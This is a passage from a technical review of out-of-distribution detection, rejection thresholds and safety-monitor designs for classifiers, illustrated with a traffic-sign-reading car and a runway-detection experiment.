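| ReAct with energy | 72.1% | 49.0% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 44.4% | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 64.0% | 34.4% | 82.3% | 68.9% |
| VarRatio | 60.4% | 29.5% | 80.5% | 68.9% |

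VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest class minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances to all classes. A familiar stop sign is close to one class and far from most others, so its distances vary a lot, whereas a strange object may be about equally far from every class.

On ImageNet-1k, the newer distance scores clearly beat the older scores, especially on far unknowns. On near unknowns for CIFAR-100, the maximum-probability score from 2016 does as well as almost any later score, and Mahalanobis++ is the worst in the table. These rankings change with the classifier and the test set, which is a reason for developers to try several detectors on their own data. The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty, since some scores did worse on the far datasets for CIFAR-100 than on the near ones.

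The gap probably exists mainly because a classifier only has to learn the differences between its own classes. A red octagon is enough to separate a stop sign from the other 42 types, so training does little to make the network represent the lettering. If an unknown red octagon with different words produces the same features as a stop sign, no formula applied to those features can separate them. A picture of a plant, however, usually has none of the expected shapes and colours.

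Earlier experiments show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues found that ODIN tended to do worse when the unfamiliar images were statistically more similar to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a neural part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style.

Differences between image collections may widen the gap. Rozumnyi and colleagues note that most test sets come from outside ImageNet, so a detector may respond to how the images were collected instead of what they show. Their own test set removes this cue. Some test sets also contain objects from known classes by mistake, which makes detectors look worse than they are. On the Textures dataset, EVA02-L's best false acceptance rate was 21.2% on the full set and 9.7% on a cleaned sample.

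### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained together on captioned pictures from the web so that an image and a matching description get similar vectors. The model can then classify an image by comparing its vector with those of the class names. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an out-of-distribution detector built on such a model needs no training on in-distribution examples.

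Let h(x) be the image's vector and t a label's vector, both scaled to length one. Rozumnyi and colleagues define the match between them as

a(x, t) = exp(h(x) · t / τ), with τ = 0.01.

A detector called MCM divides the best match by the sum of the matches for all known names, which gives another maximum softmax probability. NegLabel adds negative labels, names of things outside the known classes:

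s(x) = Σ a(x, known names) / [Σ a(x, known names) + Σ a(x, negative labels)]

Suppose an image has a similarity h(x) · t of 0.30 to "stop sign" and 0.28 to "no entry sign", and its similarities to the other classes are low enough to ignore (illustrative figures). MCM gives it a score of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88%. If "advertising board" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.32, the NegLabel score is (1 + e⁻²) / (1 + e⁻² + e²) = 13%, and the detector rejects the image.

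The choice of negative labels matters a great deal. NegLabel takes words from WordNet, a dictionary database, and keeps those least similar to the known class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each known class. They also tried the true names of the unknown objects, which a real system would not have. The table shows false acceptance rates averaged over eight vision-language models.

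| Negative labels | Plants | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from WordNet | 1.2% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| Close relatives from GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| Both lists | 5.2% | 40.7% | 58.8% |
| True names of the unknowns | – | 5.3% | 13.8% |

With both lists, the best single model accepted 51.2% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, less than any ordinary classifier in the study. On NINCO, however, EVA02-L with an ordinary detector accepted only 16.9%. Other recent work on negative labels also has trouble rejecting unknowns that resemble the known classes. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepted 18.2% of Textures images but 60.9% of NINCO.

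The large improvement from the true names shows that the models' image vectors contain much of the necessary information, and that the detector mostly lacks the right words. The car's developers can find these words more easily than most, because countries publish lists of their road signs. They could write a negative label for each foreign sign type, then check on real photographs whether the model can distinguish such small differences.

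Adapting the model to the known classes can make the detector generalize less well. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP detectors with tuned text prompts do much worse when the in-distribution images come from classes or styles absent from the tuning data. For example, a detector tuned on clean signs might reject faded ones.

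### Whether the unknowns were really unknown

CLIP-like models train on hundreds of millions of web images, so they have probably already seen many of the objects that tests treat as unknown. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) argues that a detector may then recognise an object it has effectively learned instead of inferring that it is unfamiliar, and recommends testing on specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite images.

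Checking what a model has seen is hard. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open models on popular test sets and found that existing detection methods either failed or gave inconsistent results. Their own method, which alters the content of the test items and checks whether performance drops, worked across several ways of leaking the data. But these checks only cover leaked test items, and a model can learn what a Denison barb looks like without seeing any test image.

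The objection also applies to ordinary classifiers. EVA02-L was trained on labels from ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, before its final training on ImageNet-1k. The ImageNet-OOD test images also come from ImageNet-21k, so EVA02-L had probably been trained on labelled examples of many of their classes. It accepted 18.8% of the test images, compared with 64.1% for ResNet-50, which had not been trained on those classes. Part of that difference must come from EVA02-L being a larger and better network, but we can't tell from these results how much.

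Such exposure is an advantage for the car. A sign is out-of-distribution if it is missing from the classifier's training data, and a detector that has seen foreign signs is more likely to reject them. The objection matters when developers use benchmark results to predict how the detector will handle something it has never seen, such as a sign design introduced next year. They then need test images newer than the model or absent from the web.

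### Selecting a detector

Outlier images are safer for setting one parameter, such as the clipping limit in ReAct, than for fitting a detector with hundreds of weights. Lee and Kang fitted a linear score to the features of ImageNet-1k classifiers, using both familiar and unfamiliar images. It accepted 5.0% of new images from the unfamiliar datasets used for fitting, but 35.3% of images from a dataset not used for fitting. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such drop in performance.

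For the traffic-sign car, a reasonable start would be to use Mahalanobis++ to detect strange objects, the maximum softmax probability to detect ambiguous signs, and a check on image quality. All three need little enough computation to run on every frame. Near unknowns will still go undetected, so the developers may want to add reject examples or a vision-language model, especially for foreign signs.

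| Detector | Access needed | Outlier data | Extra running time | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | None | Almost none | Strange inputs for which one class is far ahead |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Used to choose T and ε | One more forward pass and one backward pass | Unknowns with the same gaps between logits as familiar inputs |
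| Energy | Logits | None | Almost none | Unknowns that produce large logits |
| ReAct with energy | Features and last-layer weights | Noise images can serve to choose the limit | Almost none | Unknowns whose features stay within the normal range |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features and labelled training images | None for one layer; useful for weighting several | Small | Unknowns whose features lie near a class mean |
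| Nearest neighbour | Features and a stored copy for the training set | Useful for choosing k | A search through the stored features | Unknowns whose features match those of training images |
| Image statistics | The image only | None | Small | Sharp, well-lit pictures of unknown objects |
| Autoencoder or density model | The image only, plus training images | None | A second network | Plain images and unknowns that are easy to rebuild |
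| Vision-language model with negative labels | The image and the class names | None, but needs a list of negative labels | A second, usually large network | Unknowns that no negative label describes |

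## Setting the rejection threshold

Each of these detectors produces a score, but the car has to either accept or reject the input. Researchers customarily set the threshold to reject 5% of familiar inputs so that they can compare results across papers. Developers can instead derive a threshold from how bad each kind of error is, or from a limit on how often one kind may happen.

### Chow's rule

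Suppose a wrong label costs 100 units, a rejection costs 5 and a correct label costs nothing (illustrative figures). If the most probable class has probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p) × 100 on average, while rejecting always costs 5. Rejection is cheaper when

(1 − p) × 100 > 5, which means p < 0.95.

In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the penalty for a rejection to the penalty for a wrong label. Chow derived this rule in 1970. It gives the action with the lower expected penalty for every input, and so the lowest average penalty. If a wrong label has a penalty of 100 and braking on a motorway raises the penalty for a rejection to 20, the threshold falls to 0.80.

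The probabilities have to fall on the correct side of the threshold, but they don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. However, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors.

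OOD inputs cause this kind of error because softmax probabilities are conditional on the sign being a known one. The probability that the label is right is the softmax probability multiplied by the probability that the sign is known. If an advertising board gets 99% for "stop", the rule calculates an expected loss of 1 for accepting it, but the actual loss is 100. If the developers knew that one in ten images of this kind was unknown, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, and the rule would reject it. A reject class estimates this product, but only for unknowns that resemble its reject examples.

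The costs are also hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to an autopilot disengaging in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Even rough costs can be informative, though. In *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues tested classifiers on tabular data about equipment failures and network intrusions, and found that a cost-based evaluation favoured different classifiers from the standard measures.

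### When most rejections are familiar signs

Suppose 100 of 10,000 boxed images show something unknown, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar signs and 40% of unknowns (illustrative figures). The detector falsely rejects 495 familiar signs, catches 60 unknowns and misses 40, so only about 11% of its 555 rejections are unknowns. The table shows the same detector and threshold with different numbers of unknowns.

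| Unknowns in 10,000 | False rejections | Unknowns caught | Unknowns missed | Unknowns among rejections | Unknowns among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 6 | 4 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 495 | 60 | 40 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 600 | 400 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 92% | 30% |

Unknowns could become common if the car crosses a border. A much larger share of its rejections would then be correct, but it would also act on ten or fifty times as many wrong labels.

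A low share of unknowns among rejections also does not prove that the threshold is too strict. With the same costs of 100 and 5, suppose the classifier reads every familiar sign correctly. If there are 100 unknowns, accepting everything costs 10,000 units. Using the detector reduces this to 6,775 (555 rejections × 5 + 40 accepted unknowns × 100), even though about nine in ten of its rejections are mistakes. If there are only 10 unknowns, the detector raises the cost from 1,000 to about 2,930. Using the detector and accepting everything cost the same when about one input in 230 is unknown, so developers need at least a rough estimate of that rate.

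### Limiting the error rate among accepted inputs

Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid costs altogether by letting the developer set a maximum error rate for accepted inputs. Their algorithm needs a trained classifier, a confidence score such as the maximum softmax probability, and a labelled sample that the classifier hasn't trained on. It tries a series of thresholds by binary search. At each one it counts the a accepted inputs and the e wrong labels among them, then solves this equation for b:

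Σ (a choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵃ⁻ʲ = δ / k, with j running from 0 to e.

Here k is the number of thresholds tried and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The solution b is an upper limit on the true error rate, and the search is for the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping b at or below the target. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the error rate among accepted inputs is no higher than the target.

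They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 93.5%. With a target error of 1%, it accepted 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. The test error stayed below the target in all six settings, but the reported limits look too tight for the stated confidence of 99.9%. In the 1% setting, the classifier mislabelled about 31 of some 3,900 accepted sample images. For that error count, the equation gives a limit of about 1.5%, not the reported 0.99%.

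Developers often skip the equation and choose a threshold at which the measured error rate is within the target. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested this shortcut in simulations with 200 calibration points. With a 5% target, the true error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. The exact binomial limit never failed in those simulations, but with so few points it accepted less than 1% of inputs at that target.

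The guarantee covers unknown signs only at the rate at which they appear in the sample. If the sample has none, the limit on the error rate applies only to roads without unknown signs. In the table above, a car that meets 1,000 unknown signs has an error rate of at least 4.5% among accepted inputs, whatever limit its developers proved on familiar signs.

Zhou and Wang measured how badly a change of this kind can break the guarantee. They simulated six groups of data, set thresholds on three and tested on the other three. The exact method exceeded its 10% target in 27% of trials, although its guarantee allowed this in only 10%. It never exceeded the target when they mixed all six groups into both sets. In a test on machine recordings, almost all the failures came from one machine type, valves. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which limits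 several quantities at once, likewise does not claim that its guarantee holds when the data change.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking scores. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developers score N held-back familiar inputs, where a higher score means a stranger input, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To reject at most a share α of familiar inputs, they set the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. With 999 inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score.

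If a new familiar sign comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined set. The score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false rejection is at most 1%. This bound holds however the score is computed, even if the detector cannot tell familiar signs from unfamiliar ones.

This 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With one particular set of 999 signs, there is about a 46% chance that the actual false rejection rate is above 1%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to move the threshold so that the rate stays at or below α with a chosen probability. For 90% confidence, the developers would use the 994th smallest score as the threshold and so reject slightly fewer signs.

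Neither version limits false acceptances. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the guarantee only for an "inlier", meaning a familiar input. The calculation uses no unknown inputs, so it places no limit on their scores. If unknown signs had the same distribution of scores as familiar ones, the detector would accept about 99% of them and the guarantee would still hold.

Real detectors vary almost as widely. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) set ODIN's threshold to reject 5% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN then accepted 4.3% of a set of varied objects, 11.4% of a set of scenes and 50.9% of house numbers. A second detector with the same false rejection rate accepted 14.1% of the objects and only 5.0% of the house numbers. Moving a detector's threshold to lower α reduces false rejections, but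 the detector then catches no more unknowns than before, and usually fewer.

The ranking argument can limit misses if developers apply it to examples of the hazard. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set alarm thresholds using only images that contained fire or smoke. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one network missed 17.3% of these images and another missed 8.4%. Keeping misses below 5% required thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42, respectively. False alarms then occurred on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke, depending on the network and on how it combined its boxes into one score. Lowering the limit on misses to 1% raised false alarms to between 6.7% and 21.9%.

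The car's developers could also set the threshold using a collection of foreign signs. This would limit how often the car accepts other signs of the same kind, but not how often it accepts a design introduced next year.

| Procedure | Inputs used to set the threshold | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | Labelled inputs in the mix expected on the road | Share of wrong labels among accepted inputs | Number of rejections; errors under a different mix |
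| Conformal threshold on familiar inputs | Familiar inputs only | Chance of rejecting a familiar input | Acceptance of unknowns |
| Conformal threshold on a known hazard | Examples of that hazard | Chance of missing another example of it | Other hazards; false alarms |

All three assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs and that their order carries no information. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) notes that both time series and OOD data violate these assumptions. For example, thirty frames of one stop sign do not count as thirty independent calibration examples. The paper uses an adaptive method that adjusts the threshold according to recent errors. This suits forecasts that the system can soon check, but a car rarely receives the correct label for a sign it misread.

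### Two designs for safety-critical classifiers

A threshold on softmax probability cannot catch an error when the classifier assigns the wrong class a probability above the threshold. Two research groups have tried to improve on this by comparing a different score with the threshold.

Bakhshi Germi, Rahtu and Huttunen (2021), in *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing*, use a network whose weights vary randomly, so that each pass gives slightly different probabilities. They run the image through it n times and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each class's probability. They then compare the class with the highest mean against every other class, using a Z-test:

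Z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/n + σ₂²/n)

The system accepts the label only if every Z exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that "stop" averages 0.6 and "no entry" 0.4 over 20 passes. If both standard deviations are 0.1, Z is 6.3. If they are 0.3 and 0.4, Z is 1.8, and the system rejects the image if the threshold is 3.

In one test they trained on people, vehicles and background, and used animals as the unknowns. The AUROC was 0.65 for the Z-test and 0.29 for the maximum softmax probability. They counted only the part of the curve that each method could reach, so the 0.29 does not mean that softmax did worse than guessing. Many wrong labels had softmax probabilities so close to 1 that no usable threshold removed them. The Z-test reached lower false acceptance rates, which is its main advantage for safety.

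However, Z grows with the square root of n. In the example with the larger deviations, 100 passes would raise Z from 1.8 to 4, and the system would accept the same image. The required value therefore has to be set for a fixed number of passes. The test also establishes only which class has the highest average probability, so the system will still accept an advertising board that looks like a stop sign on every pass.

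In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) train a second network to predict when the classifier will fail. They run the classifier on images it has not trained on and calculate the cross-entropy loss for each. Images with a loss above a limit t are labelled "reject", and the second network learns to recognise them from the image alone. When the classifier is wrong, the true class has at most half of the probability, so the loss should be at least −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Any t below that puts all the errors in the "reject" group, along with some correct predictions made with low confidence.

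They tested this on the German traffic signs with t = 0.005, so an image counted as safe only if the correct sign had a probability above about 99.5%.

| System | Errors caught | Inputs rejected | Wrong labels left, share of all inputs | Right labels left, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | – | – | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Softmax threshold of 0.8 | 76.0% | 14.8% | 2.3% | 82.9% |
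| Second network | 77.9% | 44.7% | 2.1% | 53.2% |

The second network caught errors at all levels of probability, including the confident ones that the softmax threshold missed. But it rejected three times as many inputs and left almost the same number of errors. By Chow's reasoning, it would be worth using alone only if a wrong label were roughly 170 times as bad as a rejection. The classifier was also weak, as Scholz and colleagues acknowledge. Others have reported error rates below 1% on these signs with the same type of network and better-prepared data.

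The second network also rejected every image of three sign types, at least some of them rare, so a car with this monitor would never read those signs.

### One threshold or several

Even without a second network, a single threshold can lead to very different acceptance rates for different sign types. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set a threshold on the energy score to accept 95% of German traffic signs overall. Acceptance ranged from 75% for one class to 100% for another. The overall rate therefore changes with the mix of signs on the road, even if the appearance of each type stays the same.

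They then gave each class its own threshold, which the system applies when the classifier predicts that class. Acceptance now ranged from 93.3% to 95.0%. Because these rates are so uniform, they probably measured acceptance on the same images they used to set the thresholds, and acceptance would probably vary more on new images. Average false acceptance of unknowns rose from 32% to 34% for the energy detector and from 49% to 61% for a nearest-neighbour detector, but fell from 50% to 40% for maximum softmax probability.

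Separate thresholds also let developers account for different losses. If acting on a false "no parking" sign has a loss of 10 and a rejection has a loss of 5, Chow's threshold for that label is 0.50, while a speed limit with an error loss of 100 keeps its threshold of 0.95.

Rare signs are the main obstacle because the conformal recipe needs at least 99 familiar examples of a class to limit false rejections to 1%, or 19 to limit them to 5%. The examples should be different signs, not repeated frames of a few. Developers who cannot find enough could group similar types, such as all triangular warning signs, but the limit would then hold only for the group as a whole, and a single type could exceed it. Sandireddy's alarms, for example, met the 5% limit over all images with fire or smoke but missed more than 8% of those with smoke alone.

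A single threshold can also produce different error rates in different operating conditions. Suppose it rejects 2% of familiar signs by day and 15% at night. A more lenient threshold at night could reduce the 15% to 2%, but the car would also accept more unknown signs. The developers need to measure both error rates in each condition, and the car needs a reliable way to detect the condition, such as a light sensor.

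As a cautious alternative, Zhou and Wang set a threshold for each group and used the strictest one everywhere. In their simulations with a 10% target, this cut the share of trials that exceeded the target from 27% to 1%. It also reduced coverage from 62% to 2%, which would leave a car unable to read most signs.

### Data for tuning and data to leave alone

Developers who tune the threshold on unknowns must choose which ones to use. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* compared four kinds of tuning data for 24 monitors and nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained the same threat as the test, which is rarely possible for a real unknown. When the tuning data lacked that threat, adding a mixture of others brought no clear benefit. The study recommends using only in-distribution images, including those the classifier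 gets wrong, and choosing the threshold that best balances rejecting errors against accepting correct labels.

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) had also set the threshold using misclassified familiar images in place of unknowns. In all its tests, the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one for real unknowns. A stricter threshold is safer because it accepts fewer unknowns, but it also wrongly rejects more familiar images.

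Known classes can also serve as stand-ins. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of unknown images used for tuning can change how detectors rank. They instead leave out a few known classes, train a new network without them and tune the detector to reject them. They repeat this with different classes left out, then use the settings that work best on average with the original network. For detectors with many parameters, this worked better than tuning on random noise or slightly altered images, and for simpler ones it did about as well. For the car, leaving out a few sign types at a time would provide unknowns that closely resemble known signs and come from the same camera.

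Developers must keep the final test images out of whatever data they use to tune the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing a separate threshold for each unfamiliar test set, because a system in use has only one threshold for all of them. They chose their threshold using CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and kept it fixed for the other datasets. For ODIN, this reduced the share of house-number images accepted from 50.9% to 17.0%, but raised false rejections from 5% to 19.6%.

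The car's developers therefore need separate images for training the classifier, tuning the detector, setting the threshold and testing the result. Setting the threshold on training images would make it too strict, because the classifier usually scores those images as more familiar than new images of the same signs. The German benchmark's images come from video, so all frames of one physical sign must stay in the same set. As with reject examples, some kinds of unknown should appear only in the test set. If the developers adjust the threshold after seeing the test results, the test images have become tuning data, and the developers need new images for the final test.

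## Placing the reject decision in the system

Besides a detector with a threshold, the system needs software that withholds the label when the detector rejects an input and starts the fallback before anything acts on a wrong label. Engineers can place the reject decision before the classifier, after it, or in a separate part of the system. The placement affects which errors the system catches and how many correct classifications it loses.

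### One sign through a serial design

In a serial design, an input passes through several checks in turn, and the system acts on a label only if every check accepts it. Dario and colleagues built their runway system this way. In the traffic-sign car, a boxed image might go through these steps:

1. The car compares its GPS position, speed and light sensor with the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD covers only daylight and it is dark, the car rejects the image.
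2. Software measures the image's brightness and sharpness and compares them with the training images. A picture taken through a dirty lens fails here.
3. The classifier runs and outputs "stop" with a probability of 97%.
4. A monitor compares the classifier's internal features with those of known signs. An advertising board may fail here despite the 97%.
5. The car acts on the label, or starts its fallback if any check has failed.

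The first two checks come before the classifier because they don't need its results. The check on operating conditions uses fixed rules, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software. Separate checks also give the fallback some information about why the input was rejected. If the image check fails, the car may need a different sensor. If only the feature check fails, the cause is less clear, because odd features can come from an odd image or from the classifier misreading a normal one.

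However, false rejections accumulate when checks run in series. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent checks each reject 5% of familiar signs and accept 30% of unknown ones. Together, they accept only 0.3³ = 2.7% of unknown signs but reject 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of familiar ones.

### Three measures of a monitor's effect

To compare designs, Dario and colleagues use three shares of all inputs. Safety gain is the share on which the classifier is wrong and the monitor rejects its result. Residual hazard is the share on which the classifier is wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share on which the classifier is right but the monitor rejects. For n inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, a classifier f, and a monitor m that outputs 1 to reject and 0 to accept:

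safety gain = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

residual hazard = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0) / n

availability cost = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n

In the earlier illustrative set of 1,000 signs, the detector rejected 80 unknown signs and 10 familiar signs that the classifier would have misread, so the safety gain is 0.090. It accepted 37 wrong labels, giving a residual hazard of 0.037, and rejected 35 correct ones, giving an availability cost of 0.035. Safety gain plus residual hazard is the classifier's error rate without a monitor, here 12.7%. Safety gain plus availability cost is the share of inputs rejected, here 12.5%.

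### Nine designs compared

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), adapt nine designs, most of them from older safety-critical software.

| Design | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Self-checking classifier | The classifier computes its own trust score |
| Watchdog timer | Rejects if classification takes unusually long or finishes unusually fast |
| Input processor | Checks the input before the classifier's result is used |
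| Output processor | Checks the classifier's probabilities |
| Safety wrapper | Combines checks on the input, the output and, where possible, the internal values |
| Recovery blocks | Try one model after another until one is confident enough |
| Voting | Runs several models and accepts a label if enough of them agree |
| Weighted voting | The same, but some models count for more |
| Stacking | A further classifier learns how to combine the models' outputs |

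The tests left out only the self-checking classifier, because common classifiers have no built-in trust score, and the watchdog timer, because its results depend on the hardware.

The image tests used datasets of flowers, faces and food. The table shows averages over the three datasets for some of the simpler designs. The networks DenseNet, InceptionV3 and AlexNet supply the labels.

| Design | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Rejected |
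|---|---|---|---|
| Input processor, DenseNet | 78.7% | 18.1% | 3.2% |
| Output processor, DenseNet | 62.2% | 5.1% | 32.7% |
| Output processor, InceptionV3 | 65.6% | 6.5% | 27.9% |
| Safety wrapper, InceptionV3 | 63.8% | 6.4% | 29.7% |
| Safety wrapper, AlexNet | 49.4% | 5.6% | 44.9% |

With DenseNet, switching from the input check to the output check removed 13 wrong labels per 100 images but also lost about 16 correct ones. That could be worthwhile if the car can slow down and check again after a rejection, but not if each rejection means hard braking.

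The results on tables of sensor and network data varied even more. On data from a metro train's equipment, an input processor cut a random forest's errors from 12.6% to almost zero while rejecting 12.6% of inputs, almost all of which the forest would have misclassified. Oil leaks, a type of failure missing from the training data, made up about 12% of that test set and probably caused most of the errors. On network intrusions, a safety wrapper cut errors from 12.3% to 2.5%, but it rejected 22.3% of inputs, more than half of which would have been classified correctly.

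The output processor depends heavily on the classifier's probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8, it rejected none of the results from a decision tree that always reported 100% probability, but 62% of those from a logistic regression on the intrusion data. The group's earlier paper, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues' *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024), also tested a separate threshold for each classifier, set to reject about 15% of validation inputs. For the logistic regression, this lowered rejections from 62% to 11% but raised the errors it accepted from 1.7% to 18.8%.

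### Trying another model, or taking a vote

Recovery blocks lose fewer correct readings because a sign rejected by one model passes to the next. If each of three models independently rejects 5% of familiar signs, all three reject the same sign only about once in 8,000. But an unknown sign also has three chances to be accepted. If each model accepts 30% of unknown signs, again independently, the set accepts 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, compared with 2.7% if all three models had to accept the sign.

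The order of the models matters too. Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting with models that make few errors but may reject many inputs, and ending with more lenient ones. They built two versions for tabular data, identical except that one ended with the decision tree that never rejects. That version rejected no unknown inputs, while the other rejected between 48% and 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

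In voting, several models must agree on a label. This left the fewest wrong labels overall in the tests on both image and tabular data, though it rejected many correct results. Stacking was the only design that produced more correct labels than the original classifier, and only when there were two classes, "normal" and "anomaly". The combining classifier learned that an input rejected by other models was probably an anomaly. With 43 sign types, a rejection by the other models doesn't indicate which sign the image shows.

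Khokhar and colleagues also measured how often some of the designs rejected unfamiliar images.

| Design | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input processor | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| Output processor | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Recovery blocks, stricter version | 82% | 19% | 12% |
| Voting | 90% | 37% | 25% |
| Weighted voting | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Stacking | 90% | 22% | 20% |

The paper treats rejecting 100% of unfamiliar images as ideal, which is questionable because these included rotated, recoloured and noisy pictures of known classes, which still have correct labels. Voting may have accepted many of them because the models agreed on the right label. The input processor's figures are also hard to reconcile with its 3.2% rejection rate in the earlier table. Unfamiliar images made up a fifth of those test sets, so rejecting 83% of them would alone bring the overall rate to about 17%.

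### SPROUT, a wrapper that combines uncertainty measures

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) defines nine uncertainty measures for SPROUT, a safety wrapper for classifiers whose internal values are inaccessible. The image version uses five: the highest class probability, the entropy of the probabilities (how evenly they are spread), agreement with one other network, agreement with a group of five others, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A separate classifier, the adjudicator, uses these measures to decide whether to accept the original classifier's label.

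The adjudicator takes uncertainty values as input, not pixels, so developers can train it on one task and use it on another. The image tests checked this by training it on three datasets and testing it on a fourth. With AlexNet on photographs of food, the share of inputs misclassified and accepted fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. On CIFAR-10, SPROUT rejected almost all the errors while rejecting few inputs overall, but it helped only slightly on flowers and faces. These tests measured errors on classes the networks had trained on, so the results don't show how well SPROUT would reject an unknown sign type.

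The best result was on tabular network data, where a logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of inputs and left no errors among the rest, so it rejected hardly any correct predictions.

Agreement with the five other networks contributed most to the image adjudicator's decisions, with 48% of the total importance compared with 9% for the autoencoder. It also takes a lot of computation, because every image has to go through several networks. The image version takes about five times as long as the classifier alone. A car with little spare computing power could keep only the probability and entropy checks, which need almost no computation, but it would lose the most informative measure.

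### Three monitors on a runway approach

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is the clearest test of a full serial design. The first monitor uses position and attitude data from separate sensors to check that the aircraft is inside a specified approach path, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled by no more than 10 degrees. The second monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training images. A small neural network then draws a box around the runway. The third monitor compares that network's internal features with the ranges previously recorded for correct detections.

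The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways, none of them used in training. A result counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or if its box overlapped the true box by less than 0.7, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This threshold is stricter than the usual 0.5. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejections |
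|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Conditions and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| Conditions and features | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| Image and features | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

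Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The separate gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain is about three-quarters of that because the monitors overlap.

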